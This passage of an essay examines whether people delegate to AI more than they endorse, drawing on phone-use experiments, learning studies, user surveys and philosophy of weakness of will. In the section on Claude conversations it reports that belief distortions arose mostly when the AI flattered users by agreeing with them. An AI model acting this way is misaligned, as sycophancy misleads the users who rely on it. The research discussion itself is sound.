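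The size of the trap is uncertain. The researchers said they would go ahead with the joint deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The results also depend on how the researchers asked. About 60% of TikTok users would have paid for everyone to leave, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok. Among Instagram users, 46% would have paid for everyone to leave, and 57% said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

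Someone in such a trap would not escape it by limiting only her own use, because she would be left out while her friends stayed. For the same reason, a trap can't easily explain why people in Allcott and colleagues' experiment set limits for themselves alone. The two problems can reinforce each other, though, because someone who uses Instagram more than she planned gives her friends more reason to be there.

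The firm in which 100 managers each gained by delegating, but all lost when everyone did, was in this kind of trap. To look for such a trap in a real firm, researchers could ask managers how much they would have to be paid to give up their AI assistants for a month, first alone and then along with all their colleagues. If managers would want money to stop alone but would pay for everyone to stop, more self-control would not help them.

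### Why few people pay for limits

Only 5% of the people who completed Allcott and colleagues' first survey already used an app to limit their phone use, which is odd if so many people want to use their phones less. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, points out that commitment devices are rare in general, and shows that present-biased people often have good reasons to refuse them.

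In Laibson's main example, someone with present bias (β = 0.7) has to do a task that takes an hour. Her hour is worth between $0 and $40 on any given day, $20 on average, and each day of delay costs her $5. If she commits to doing the task tomorrow, it costs her $20 on average. If she stays free to choose, she waits for a day when her hour is worth less than about $14.70, and her average cost under Laibson's formulas is about $16, including the losses from delay. Someone without present bias would average $15, so procrastination costs her only about $1, while committing would cost her about $4 more than staying free. Even a sophisticated person, who foresees her own procrastination, would therefore refuse a free commitment.

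She would accept the commitment with other numbers, but naivety and fees make this less likely. If she expects her future β to be 0.85, she sees less need for a commitment. A price of $5, including the trouble of setting it up, removes nearly all the cases in which even a sophisticated person would want one. Laibson expects more people to use commitments that are free or nearly free, which fits the popularity of the free phone limits.

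So a lack of demand for limits doesn't show that people endorse what they do. Demand for limits is not clear evidence of overuse either, as Carrera, Royer and colleagues found in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019). They offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. 49% chose the conditional payment, though someone who trusts herself has no reason to accept the condition.

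The researchers also offered people $80 on the condition that they went to the gym *fewer* than a certain number of times. Between 27% and 34% accepted, depending on the number. About half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less, so they can't all have been fighting a temptation to skip the gym. Carrera and colleagues conclude that many people misjudge such unfamiliar offers. Members who had just learned that people at their gym overestimate their visits were less likely to take a contract to go more, although the information should have made them more aware of their self-control problems.

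Mistaken commitments can be expensive. Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who accepted the 12-visit contract were $18.69 worse off on average, partly because many failed to reach the target. *When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment with a savings account that let low-income clients choose their own penalty for missing payments. In that experiment, 55% of clients defaulted and lost money.

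Allcott and colleagues argue that this problem affects their study less. Their participants set limits repeatedly and kept them for weeks, and those who set stricter limits also tended to report more signs of addiction. A person who accepts a phone limit by mistake can raise it the next day, while the gym members chose only once.

According to Lukoff and colleagues, stricter tools for limiting screen time generally work better, but they frustrate people, who then stop using them. A short delay before someone can extend a limit may be a good compromise if temptation passes quickly. A tool that works in one setting may also create problems in another. Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2025), in *From Distraction to Dedication*, tested an app that rewards students for leaving their phones alone in class. Students who used it concentrated better and attended more classes, but they studied less outside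 class, and any improvement in their grades was too small to distinguish from chance.

Some people want to use a product differently instead of less. When Lukoff and colleagues asked 606 YouTube users what they would like to change, about half of the goals concerned which videos they watched and only a third concerned how much they watched. A manager might be content with how much she delegates to AI but wish she had kept different decisions for herself.

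### From social media to AI

These studies mostly concern leisure, whereas people usually delegate to an AI to get work done. The participants who wanted to spend 22% less time on Facebook did not, on average, want to change how much they used email or maps. Bursztyn and colleagues found no trap for map apps, and only 5% of respondents wanted a world without them. An assistant that answers complaints is probably more like email or maps than Facebook, but a chatbot that people talk to for fun may be closer to social media.

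The larger benefits also mean that the 31% figure can't be applied to delegation. In Allcott and colleagues' model, a temptation of $1.09 an hour has a large effect because people get so little from much of their time on the apps. Paying them $2.50 an hour to use the apps less cut their use by 39%. The value of delegating may vary far more from one decision to the next. If the manager had to be paid $26.80 an hour, instead of $2.68, to delegate an hour less per day, a temptation of $1.09 an hour would add only about 2.4 minutes of delegation per day. The temptation to escape an hour of tedious work may be much stronger than $1.09, though.

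Social media companies also design features such as autoplay and endless feeds to hold people's attention, and these may cause some of the overuse. A faithful AI would not try to prolong its own use, but the company selling it might still design the rest of the product to encourage more delegation.

On the other hand, people notice the costs of social media sooner than the costs of delegating. Someone who stays up late with her phone is tired the next morning, but a manager who stops reviewing proposals may not notice for months that she has lost touch with her department, and may never connect a bad decision to that loss. Few people would notice if relying on a map app had weakened their sense of direction. If the costs of delegating to AI are as hard to notice, people could delegate far too much and still report little regret, state an ideal close to their actual use and show no interest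 in limits.

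## Evidence on whether people delegate to AI more than they endorse

The argument that people delegate too much because they overlook the harms depends on those harms being real. One possible harm is lost skill. Liu and colleagues found that people solved fewer problems just after losing access to an AI, but the sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so they don't show whether the loss persists. A manager who has an AI write her reports would care more about what she can still do weeks later.

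### What people can do after working with AI

*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students who had practised mathematics with an unrestricted version of GPT-4 scored 17% lower once they lost access to it. Another version, which gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions, did little or no later harm.

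Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, mention a similar loss among software engineers. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that engineers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without the assistant.

Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result in an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. Each student had 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tools, and 68% of them did. Right afterwards, all the students took a test on which AI was not allowed. Those without earlier AI access got 56.3% of the questions right, and those with access scored 6.7 percentage points higher. Some of this gain may come from cheating, since students with AI access broke the test's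 rules more often, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most about a third. On a longer test without AI a week later, the group with earlier access still scored 5.1 percentage points higher.

How students used the AI seems to matter. Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the AI users by their ChatGPT conversations. Of these users, 49% had worked with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, while 32% had let it do the work for them, mostly by having it draft text. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far each group was ahead of students without AI access.

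| | Test, same day | Test, a week later | Essay written with AI available | Essay written a week later without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with the AI | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Let the AI do the work | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

Students who let the AI do the work wrote much better essays while they had it, but the advantage was gone a week later. Students chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and none of the second-week estimates is clearly different from zero. Still, there is no sign that students who let the AI do the work learned less than those without it.

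The conflict with Bastani and colleagues' results may come partly from how much practice the AI replaced. Contractor and Reyes compare their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments, and find an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The losses often come from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and the gains from designs where it acts as a coach. They also cite a 2026 study by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results. The exam losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks, which suggests that the AI had done the homework.

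The time limit in the Middlebury experiment probably helped too. Students with AI access spent less of their 35 minutes writing and more reading and searching for information. At home, they could have stopped early. Contractor and Reyes don't claim that AI raises learning overall. Similarly, a manager who saves an hour by delegating her reports could spend it talking to customers or on something that teaches her nothing about her department.

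Delegation can therefore have drawbacks later, but someone may knowingly accept them. For example, an engineer who needs a programming library only once loses little by not learning it.

### Regret in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* comes closer to measuring endorsement, because some people told the AI that they regretted what they had done with its help. The researchers, some from Anthropic, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Since a conversation rarely reveals what someone values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for each outcome. The table combines figures from the study and from Anthropic's summary of it.

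| Type of potential | Example of a severe case | Severe cases | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user relies on the AI for moral judgments | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

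The last column also includes moderate cases, so it can show higher rates than the column before it.

Distorted beliefs mostly arose when Claude flattered users by agreeing with them, which a faithful AI should not do. Distorted actions were closer to delegation, since users asked what to do or say, Claude gave them a plan or a finished message, and they usually accepted it. In the cases with signs of harm, people had typically sent messages drafted by Claude to partners, former partners or relatives, and many regretted it immediately, using phrases such as "It wasn't me".

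About 1 in 113 conversations had moderate potential for distorted actions, and adding the severe cases brings the total to about 0.9% of all conversations. Signs that the harm had happened appeared in 0.018% of all conversations, or about one in 50 of those with moderate or severe potential. The true rate of regret among people who delegate this much is probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the AI. But someone may regret a message only because the reply was unkind, even though sending it was a reasonable decision.

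The researchers also looked for dependence on Claude, and found severe cases in about 1 in 2,500 conversations. An AI-written summary of many conversations describes one group of these users as including people who kept coming back compulsively after saying they intended to act independently. This is what time inconsistency would look like, but the researchers warn that such summaries are not always accurate. They do not say how many people behaved this way.

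The risk also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

### What users' ratings can show

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 Claude.ai conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgments that were not their own. Users who had come to believe something false and acted on it still gave high ratings.

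These ratings don't establish that people like delegating at the time and regret it later. The researchers identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, and a person who writes that she should have trusted her intuition is unlikely to click thumbs up, so low ratings are to be expected in that category. The two sets of ratings also come from different conversations, so they don't show anyone changing her mind. To test for that, researchers would have to ask the same people for a rating on the day and again a month later, including those for whom everything went well.

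High ratings are also weak evidence of endorsement. Users who had adopted false beliefs were satisfied because they hadn't noticed that the beliefs were false, like Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries about her health. Users rate whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that asked them to decide for themselves. The people who rate conversations may also not be typical users.

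The ratings could still do harm if companies used them to train AI. *Who's in Charge?* tests a "preference model", which predicts which answers people will prefer and helps train an AI to give them. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to lead an AI to take over users' judgments, and found that the model neither encouraged nor discouraged answers that did this much. It had been trained to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, so a model trained only on users' ratings might do worse.

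The rated conversations also go back further than the others. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain this, because the share also rose within those topics. But different people may have started rating conversations, and users may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems. People may also have sent less feedback about basic mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, which would make other conversations a larger part of the sample. So the rise doesn't establish that people in general now delegate more than they would endorse.

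### People who call themselves dependent

In the summer of 2025, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week (*Always Want to Use it for Everything*, 2026). About a quarter (74 people) agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. These people typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others typically used them several times a week.

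Some participants' comments fit weakness of will. One admitted turning to chatbots too quickly while knowing it would probably be better to do the work unaided. Others seemed to approve of what they were doing. A student who expected never to need the material said, "I use the AI chatbot to just get it over with." A programmer noticed their coding skills fading, but felt "a pressure in the world to move faster" and thought hours of unaided work brought little return.

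Feeling dependent on AI also doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use it less. The typical participant who said they were dependent disagreed with the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots". This group also had more positive views of AI than other participants and more often said they used it to improve their abilities. People depend on glasses and electricity without wishing they used them less, and some of these participants may see chatbots the same way.

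The comments show that some people feel they delegate against their better judgment, but not how many. The participants were not a representative sample, and Milton and colleagues recruited some through a newsletter for interns at Microsoft. The researchers also asked participants to describe dependence, but not how much they would ideally delegate.

### What people want to keep for themselves

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much they would ideally delegate to AI. Between April and July 2026, each participant considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

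| Amount the AI should do | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| All of it | 15.0% |

People were most willing to delegate travel and communication tasks and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support, where 31.8% of answers were "none". They wanted to delegate more when they trusted the AI, expected to save money or had already used AI for the same task. Those who worried that life would become less fulfilling wanted to delegate less.

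Many respondents wanted the AI to do the work but leave important decisions to them. One wanted it to find an appointment time but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues emphasise this preference, although only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for approval or some other kind of control. Other respondents may have taken such control for granted. If so, they could end up delegating more than they want when their software stops requiring their approval, as it does for many programmers who use AI agents.

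The respondents were reluctant to delegate emotional support, whereas some users ask Claude to judge their relationships. But these are different people, and the users with the most intense conversations may want more help than the average person does. "Communication" is also such a broad category that someone can be glad to have an AI arrange a meeting and still regret letting it write to her sister.

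Wheeler and colleagues didn't record how much of each task people actually delegate, so their survey can't show whether people delegate more than they endorse. The phone studies measured both actual and preferred use, but a similar study of AI would have to ask about particular tasks, since a person could want to delegate more of her travel planning and less of her writing. It might well find that people delegate less than they want to overall, given that two-thirds of the answers in the Wheeler survey favoured delegating at least a moderate amount.

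### Parents who would rather no student used AI

People can also want to delegate to AI while disliking how much everyone delegates. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child, worth $60. Parents named a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. Depending on their answers, they could actually receive the subscription or money instead.

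For every additional 10% of teenagers who used AI, parents were willing to pay $1.83 more. Going from 20% to 80% therefore raised this amount by about $11, or more than 60%. Follow-up experiments suggest that parents did not see wider use as a sign of quality. Wider use also didn't change how important they thought skills such as critical thinking were. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that parents fear their child will fall behind. But this fear can't explain all of the demand, since by these figures parents would pay roughly $17 even when only 20% of other teenagers used AI.

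All of the parents read that AI improves performance on writing and language tasks while students use it. About half also read about the Turkish experiment, in which later test scores fell by nearly 20%. Before reading this, parents on average thought that AI would improve students' quantitative skills. Those who read about the fall in scores came to expect harm on average, but were willing to pay almost exactly as much as the others. However, they were more likely to prefer a world in which no students were allowed to use AI (57%, compared with 44% of the others).

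Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. If other children use AI to get better grades, a parent who refuses it puts her child at a disadvantage now in exchange for better skills later. A parent may therefore endorse buying AI, given what other families do, and still vote to ban it. The 100 managers who all lost by delegating had the same problem.

Present bias could also make parents give too little weight to skills their children will need in several years, but it doesn't explain why they would pay more when other children use AI. Rivalry explains that better. Neither fully explains why the warning didn't reduce what parents would pay. A present-biased parent still gives later costs some weight, and a parent worried about rivals still cares about her child's skills, so both should offer at least a little less after bad news. Perhaps parents thought their own child would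 use AI sensibly, or would use a free version anyway, in which case refusing the subscription would do little to protect the child.

### Mistaken beliefs and real benefits

People may also delegate because they expect too much from AI. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI access had changed, or would have changed, their score on the test a week later. Students without access thought it would have added 25.2 percentage points, about five times the actual effect of 5.1 points. Students with access guessed 3.8 points, which was close to the actual effect.

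Experience doesn't always correct people's beliefs about how much AI helps them. In METR's early study, AI slowed programmers down, but they still believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

Some of the regret in the Claude conversations could have the same cause. A person who asks an AI to write a message to her partner may assume that it will write roughly what she would have written. If she realizes only after sending the message that it doesn't sound like her, she misjudged the AI rather than giving in to temptation. Knowing how the AI writes would help her more than a limit on how often she can use it.

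Ignorance of the risks seems less important, at least among students. When Contractor and Reyes asked how AI affects learning, students said in 54% of the classifiable answers that the effect depends on how people use AI. Most students who described any effect on learning named both a benefit and a harm. The parents who read about the Turkish experiment also understood the warning but did not act on it. Someone who knows about a risk in general may still not know whether handing a particular task to AI today is a bad idea.

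In many cases people may be right to delegate as much as they do. Middlebury students with AI access enjoyed the task more and remembered more a week later. Most of the Claude conversations had no meaningful potential for any of the three distortions. Someone who delegates a lot under these conditions, and would choose the same amount in advance, is not delegating more than they endorse.

### An experiment with limits on AI use

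None of these studies compared how much people planned to delegate with how much they later delegated. A direct test could have people choose how much to delegate on two dates, as in the experiments on present bias and tedious work, and offer them voluntary limits, as in the phone experiment that produced the 31% estimate.

Participants might write ten short reports a week on a subject they are learning, with an AI available to write any of them. At the end of the study, they would take a test without AI and earn more for a better score, so delegating a report would save effort now but reduce their earnings later. A week ahead, participants would choose how many of the ten reports to delegate, and they would choose again on the day. A random draw would decide which choice counted, so both would matter. Because the researchers would set the amount of work, a sudden busy week at the office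 could not explain a change between the two choices.

The likely causes of heavy delegation predict different results:

| Cause | Choice on the day, compared with the plan | Effect of accurate information about the AI | Limits people would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Delegate more | The gap remains | On their own use, if they foresee the problem |
| Exaggerated belief in the AI | About the same | Both the plan and the choice fall | None |
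| Pressure from others | About the same | Little change | On everyone's use at once |
| Real benefit | About the same | Little change | None |

The researchers could test for pressure by paying some participants according to their rank in a group and asking them how much money a limit on themselves would be worth to them, and how much a limit on the whole group would be worth.

Half of the participants could also set a weekly limit on how many reports they delegated, and any change to the limit took effect only the next day. If they kept using these limits, delegated less and did better on the final test, it would be hard to argue that they had endorsed their earlier level of delegation. A lack of interest in the limits would be harder to interpret, for the reasons Laibson gives.

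The experiment should also offer a minimum on delegation, to detect people who misunderstand the offer, as some gym members seem to have done. If the same people asked for both a maximum and a minimum, the researchers would have reason to distrust their answers. But a person who asked only for a minimum might have a different problem, such as putting off learning to use the AI.

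## Weakness of will or a change of mind

Even if an experiment showed that people delegate more to AI when the time comes than they had planned, they might defend the later choice as the better one. If they changed their minds for good reasons, the gap between plan and choice doesn't show that they delegate more than they endorse.

Suppose a magazine editor resolves in January to make all hiring decisions herself, because she wants to know the people who write for her. In February she lets an AI assistant rank the applications. In March she reads only the five it ranks highest, and in April only the top one. By June the assistant chooses the writers and sends the offers on her instructions.

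At least three explanations fit this record. The editor may think in June that she ought to choose the writers herself, but let the assistant do it anyway. Philosophers call this akrasia, which means acting against what one judges best at the time. She may instead have come to think that the assistant should choose, but only because she was tired of reading applications. This is a judgment shift, in which her judgment changes so that the act no longer conflicts with it. Or she may have seen the assistant pick good writers for months and concluded, with good reason, that her resolution was a mistake.

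### Whether people act against their own judgment

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that akrasia is possible. Most people, he says, believe that someone can know what is best and still do something else because he is "overcome by pleasure". Socrates gets his listeners to agree that things are good only because they bring pleasure or prevent pain, now or later. He then replaces "pleasure" with "good" in the popular explanation. It now says that a person does what he knows to be bad because he is overcome by good, which Socrates finds ridiculous. He argues that someone who accepts a large harm for a small pleasure has measured them wrongly, because pleasures and pains, like objects, look larger when they are near. He concludes that what people call being overcome by pleasure is ignorance.

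The error Socrates describes resembles present bias. He would say that an editor who avoids the effort of hiring has misjudged its later benefit and needs to learn to measure it accurately. But someone with present bias may know exactly how large the benefit is and still give it less weight when she acts.

The argument also assumes there is only one kind of good. Socrates tells his listeners they can still take back their agreement if they name a good other than pleasure. The editor could name one, since she wants both a free evening and responsibility for whom she hires. If these are different kinds of good, it is no longer absurd to say that she chose the one she thought less important.

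Aristotle partly agrees with Socrates. In *Characters Other Than Virtue and Vice*, the seventh book of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguishes having knowledge from using it. A person overcome by a strong desire has knowledge only as someone asleep or drunk does, and may recite the right principle as an actor recites lines. Such a person can also know a general rule without applying it to a particular case. The editor might sincerely believe that she should make all hiring decisions and never notice that the assistant has already made the decision when she reads only one application.

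That describes the spring well, but it doesn't cover someone who knows what she is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) quotes an example from J. L. Austin in which he takes two portions of an ice cream dessert that has one for each guest. He doesn't lose control or snatch at the food. People often give in to temptation calmly, he says, and "even with finesse".

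The philosopher R. M. Hare nevertheless sided with Socrates. He argued that part of sincerely judging that you ought to do something is doing it if you can. On his view, an editor who says "I really should read these myself" but doesn't is either psychologically unable to read them or means only that other people would say she should. But it seems unlikely that one of these explanations fits everyone who watches television when they think they should be working.

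Donald Davidson's 1970 paper on the subject is the starting point for most later work. In his definition, a person acts incontinently if she does something intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. He was certain that people do this, but he also found two principles plausible that seem to rule it out:

1. If someone wants to do one thing more than another and believes she is free to do either, she will do the one she wants more, if she does either intentionally.
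2. If someone judges that one thing would be better than another, she wants to do it more.

Davidson's solution is that the editor's judgment about what is "better, all things considered" is conditional on the reasons she has considered. The principles concern an unconditional judgment that one option is better. The editor can hold that all her reasons, taken together, favour reading the applications without concluding unconditionally that reading them is better. According to Tenenbaum, Davidson thinks that she even concludes unconditionally that letting the assistant choose is better. Many philosophers reject this, and some think that people can act against their unconditional judgment too.

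The dispute affects how a researcher should question the editor. If Davidson is right, an akratic editor who is asked, as she delegates, whether delegating is better might say "yes", as would an editor who had changed her mind. To tell them apart, the researcher would have to ask each editor what all her reasons support when taken together, and even then she might not have a settled answer.

### Breaking a resolution

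Richard Holton argues that weakness of will isn't the same as akrasia, or acting against one's own judgment. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but has never intended to. The man is akratic when he eats meat, but we wouldn't ordinarily call him weak-willed. We would if he had repeatedly vowed to stop and kept giving in.

Holton defines a resolution as an intention formed partly to defeat desires the person expects to have later, and weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of those desires. By this definition, the editor could be weak-willed even if she sincerely believes in June that the assistant should choose. In January she expected reading applications to become tiresome, and she resolved to read them anyway. If tiredness then changed her judgment, her resolution failed in the situation she made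 it for.

Breaking a resolution isn't always weakness of will. Holton gives the example of someone who resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. By the second day he is desperately thirsty, and it would be stubborn of him to continue. Holton also thinks it isn't weakness of will to give up a resolution after losing a belief it rested on, even if the new belief is unreasonable, unless the new belief is a rationalisation produced by the temptation. If the editor resolved to do the hiring because she thought an AI couldn't recognise good writing, and she no longer thinks so, then whether delegating it is weakness of will depends on whether the temptation to delegate changed her mind.

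Some resolutions also deserve to be broken. In the chapter *Continence and incontinence not identical with keeping and breaking a resolution*, Aristotle gives the example of Neoptolemus, a character in a play by Sophocles. Ulysses persuades him to lie, but Neoptolemus abandons the plan because he loves the truth. Aristotle compares obstinate people to incontinent ones because their enjoyment of winning arguments keeps them from changing their minds. An editor who keeps reading every application out of pride would show no more self-control than one who stops out of laziness.

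Holton claimed that his definition captures what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will. He later admitted in *What in the world is weakness of will?* that this was rash, and surveys of how people use the phrase suggest that it covers several loosely related failings. When judging handovers, whether temptation can change a judgment matters more than what we call the result.

### How temptation changes judgments

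Two studies described earlier as evidence of projection bias suggest that a passing desire can affect how people value something they will only get later. Heroin addicts valued a later extra dose more highly just before their regular dose than just after it, and office workers were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack for the following week when they were hungry.

Holton cites work by Karniol and Miller that is closer to the editor's situation. They found that people who thought about the benefits of resisting a temptation were more likely to give in, because the temptation made those benefits seem less valuable. This happened only when the rewards for resisting and for giving in were similar in size. If resisting brought a much larger reward, thinking about it seemed to strengthen people's resolve. The manager in the first example also lapsed when the rewards were close, skipping the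 moderately useful reviews but still doing the very valuable ones. On a busy evening, the editor may therefore weaken her resolution by going over her reasons for it.

In Walter Mischel's experiments, children could have one cookie at any time by ringing a bell, or two if they waited for an adult to return. Those who could see the cookies gave in much sooner, whether they saw the one or the two. Children who waited often sang, covered their eyes or made up games. Holton thinks the sight of the cookies led those who gave in to reconsider. But Mischel measured how long children waited, not what they thought was best, so the children who rang the bell may still have believed that two cookies were worth the wait.

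None of these studies tracked how people judge whether to keep a resolution. Researchers could do this by showing editors the same record of an AI assistant's hires and asking whether it should take over reading applications. They would tell half the editors beforehand that they would have to keep reading applications whatever they answered. If the other editors, who could save themselves work, said yes more often, the difference would measure how far temptation had shifted their judgment.

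### When to stick to a plan

If judgments can shift like this, the editor has some reason to distrust a sudden conviction that the assistant should choose. But she can't always stick to her January judgment, or she would never learn anything. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, looks for a middle way. His example is someone who likes to work after dinner and has a policy of drinking only one glass of wine. Every evening, he briefly thinks that a second glass would be better just this once.

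Bratman argues that the policy has a better claim than the wish for a second glass to represent what the person really stands for, because the policy organises his life over time and the wish concerns only this evening. He also argues that stable plans are useful because people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. They should therefore presume in favour of what they have already decided. A person's present view of what is best normally overrides this presumption, and Bratman calls following a plan just because one made it "policy worship". But the presumption still holds if the person knows that he would later regret giving in and be glad he had held out.

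The regret test works well for wine, because by the next morning the temptation is gone and the drinker cares about the same things as before. It works less well for the editor, who after six months of delegating may have lost interest in applications and forgotten what she used to notice in them. She would then feel no regret, but her lack of regret would be a result of the handover. The result also depends on when she applies the test. She might be content after six months but sorry after three years, once she realises she hardly knows her own writers.

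*Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (Hinchman, 2010) challenges the test on different grounds. It offers a counterexample and argues that commitment depends on whether a person can trust herself over time. In the editor's case, this would mean asking which of her judgments she has reason to trust. She formed the January judgment before she had any experience with the assistant, and she may have formed the June one under pressure.

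Holton answers that a resolution gives a person a reason not to reopen the question when the temptation prompts her to. Once she has reopened it, the resolution is only one consideration among many, and revising it may well be reasonable. He compares suspending a resolution to removing the bolts from a sluice gate to feel the force of the water. The editor may be wrong to reconsider late in the evening with sixty applications unread, even if she then reasons carefully. This criticism doesn't apply if she reconsiders at a quarterly planning meeting.

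One worry about this view is that people could create reasons out of nothing, just by resolving to do things. Holton avoids this by saying that a resolution is a reason not to reconsider, rather than a further reason to act. In later work, he described a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and another not to let temptation deflect the first. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. For example, an editor tired enough to drop the applications may also drop her rule against reconsidering.

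### Bargaining with later selves

In *Recursive Self-Prediction*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie explains willpower without assuming a special faculty for it. He argues that people discount the future so steeply at short delays that their motives at different times conflict. A person can partly resolve the conflict by treating similar choices as moves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Here the players are the same person at different times. If the editor sees tonight's decision as a test case for all later ones, she has more reason to make it herself.

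The β-δ model shows how this could work, although Ainslie uses a different discounting curve. Suppose the numbers are the same as for the manager's reviews, so that making a hiring decision herself is worth −0.8 to the editor on the day but +0.7 beforehand. If she considered only tonight's decision, she would delegate it. But if she believes that she will make the next two decisions herself only if she makes this one, the total value of making it is −0.8 + 1.4 = +0.6, so she reads the applications.

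Holton doubts that a reasonable person would hold such beliefs. She would have to think that giving in tonight means giving in later, but many smokers quit only after several failed attempts. She would also have to think that holding out tonight means holding out later, though resolutions often get harder to keep. He adds that keeping a resolution feels like a struggle, not like one desire outweighing another. That feeling is fairly weak evidence against Ainslie, since a conflict between two strong desires could also feel like a struggle.

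If Ainslie is right, gradual delegation is especially dangerous to resolutions. Letting an assistant rank the applications hardly looks like a precedent for letting it send offers. The editor can also tell herself that summer interns or website writers are a special case. Without a test case, only the value of the single decision could hold her to the resolution, and that value is −0.8.

### How to tell the explanations apart

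These accounts suggest four things to look for when someone has delegated more than she planned.

| | Akrasia | Judgment shift through temptation | Justified revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she thinks after a quiet week away | She should choose the writers, as she has thought all along | She should choose them, as she thought in January | The assistant should choose them |
| When the new judgment appeared | Never, or later as an excuse | Under pressure, around the time of the handover | Before the handover |
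| Regret | Uneasy even while delegating | Once the pressure has passed | Little, unless things go badly |
| Role of evidence | Doesn't change her judgment | She looks for it to support what she wants to do | It changed her judgment, and could have done the opposite |

Each sign can mislead. Regret may only mean that a good decision turned out badly. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret the poor ratings that some Claude users gave after acting on its advice. Her judgment may be unchanged after a week away because she keeps repeating the excuse to herself, and a sensible person may try a handover first and judge it afterwards. Evidence is probably the most informative of the four signs, but only if we know how she used it.

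Suppose the editor's emails show that she first let the assistant choose a writer on the evening before a print deadline, and didn't praise its choices until two weeks later. In July, after a holiday, she still thinks it should do the hiring, and she regrets nothing. The order of events suggests that she made up a justification, but her settled view in July suggests that she has changed her mind. Both can be true, because she may have given in to temptation in the spring and learned afterwards that the assistant was good.

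She then checks the results. Of the last 20 writers the assistant chose, 16 delivered usable work, compared with 15 of the last 20 she chose herself. With so few hires, the assistant could really be somewhat worse or better than she is at choosing writers. But it saves her many evenings, so it may only need to be about as good. This looks like a justified revision if she would have taken the hiring back had only 8 of the 20 worked out. If she would have blamed weak applicants and carried on, something other than the evidence convinced her.

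The check would measure the share of usable articles, so it would still not settle whether she was right to give up her original aim of knowing the people who write for her. She might have decided that knowing them matters less than she had thought, or she might simply have stopped thinking about it.

### When there is no moment of decision

Holton's definition applies most easily when someone revises a resolution at a particular moment, and the editor may never have done so. A ranking isn't a hiring decision, and when she read five applications in March she was still choosing. Even in April she could have rejected the top candidate. If someone had asked her on any of these days whether she had given up her resolution, she could honestly have said no.

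One response is that she never reconsidered anything and just stopped paying attention. Holton says that a resolution to change a habit can't work unthinkingly, since a person who wants to stop smoking has to notice when she has picked up a cigarette. The editor would have to notice when she had stopped choosing. Holton also cites evidence that resolutions are far less effective without a plan for carrying them out. If she had resolved to read every application for staff jobs on Tuesday mornings, she would have been more likely to keep her resolution, and she could easily have identified the first Tuesday she missed.

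A deeper difficulty is that her judgment in June partly results from delegating. Suppose that in January 80% of the writers she chose worked out, while 75% of the assistant's choices would have. By June she is out of practice and only 65% of her choices would work out, while the assistant's rate is still 75%. She now believes, correctly, that the assistant chooses better than she does. Her judgment rests on evidence, she would still hold it after a month's holiday, and she does not regret it. By all of these signs, she has justifiably changed her mind.

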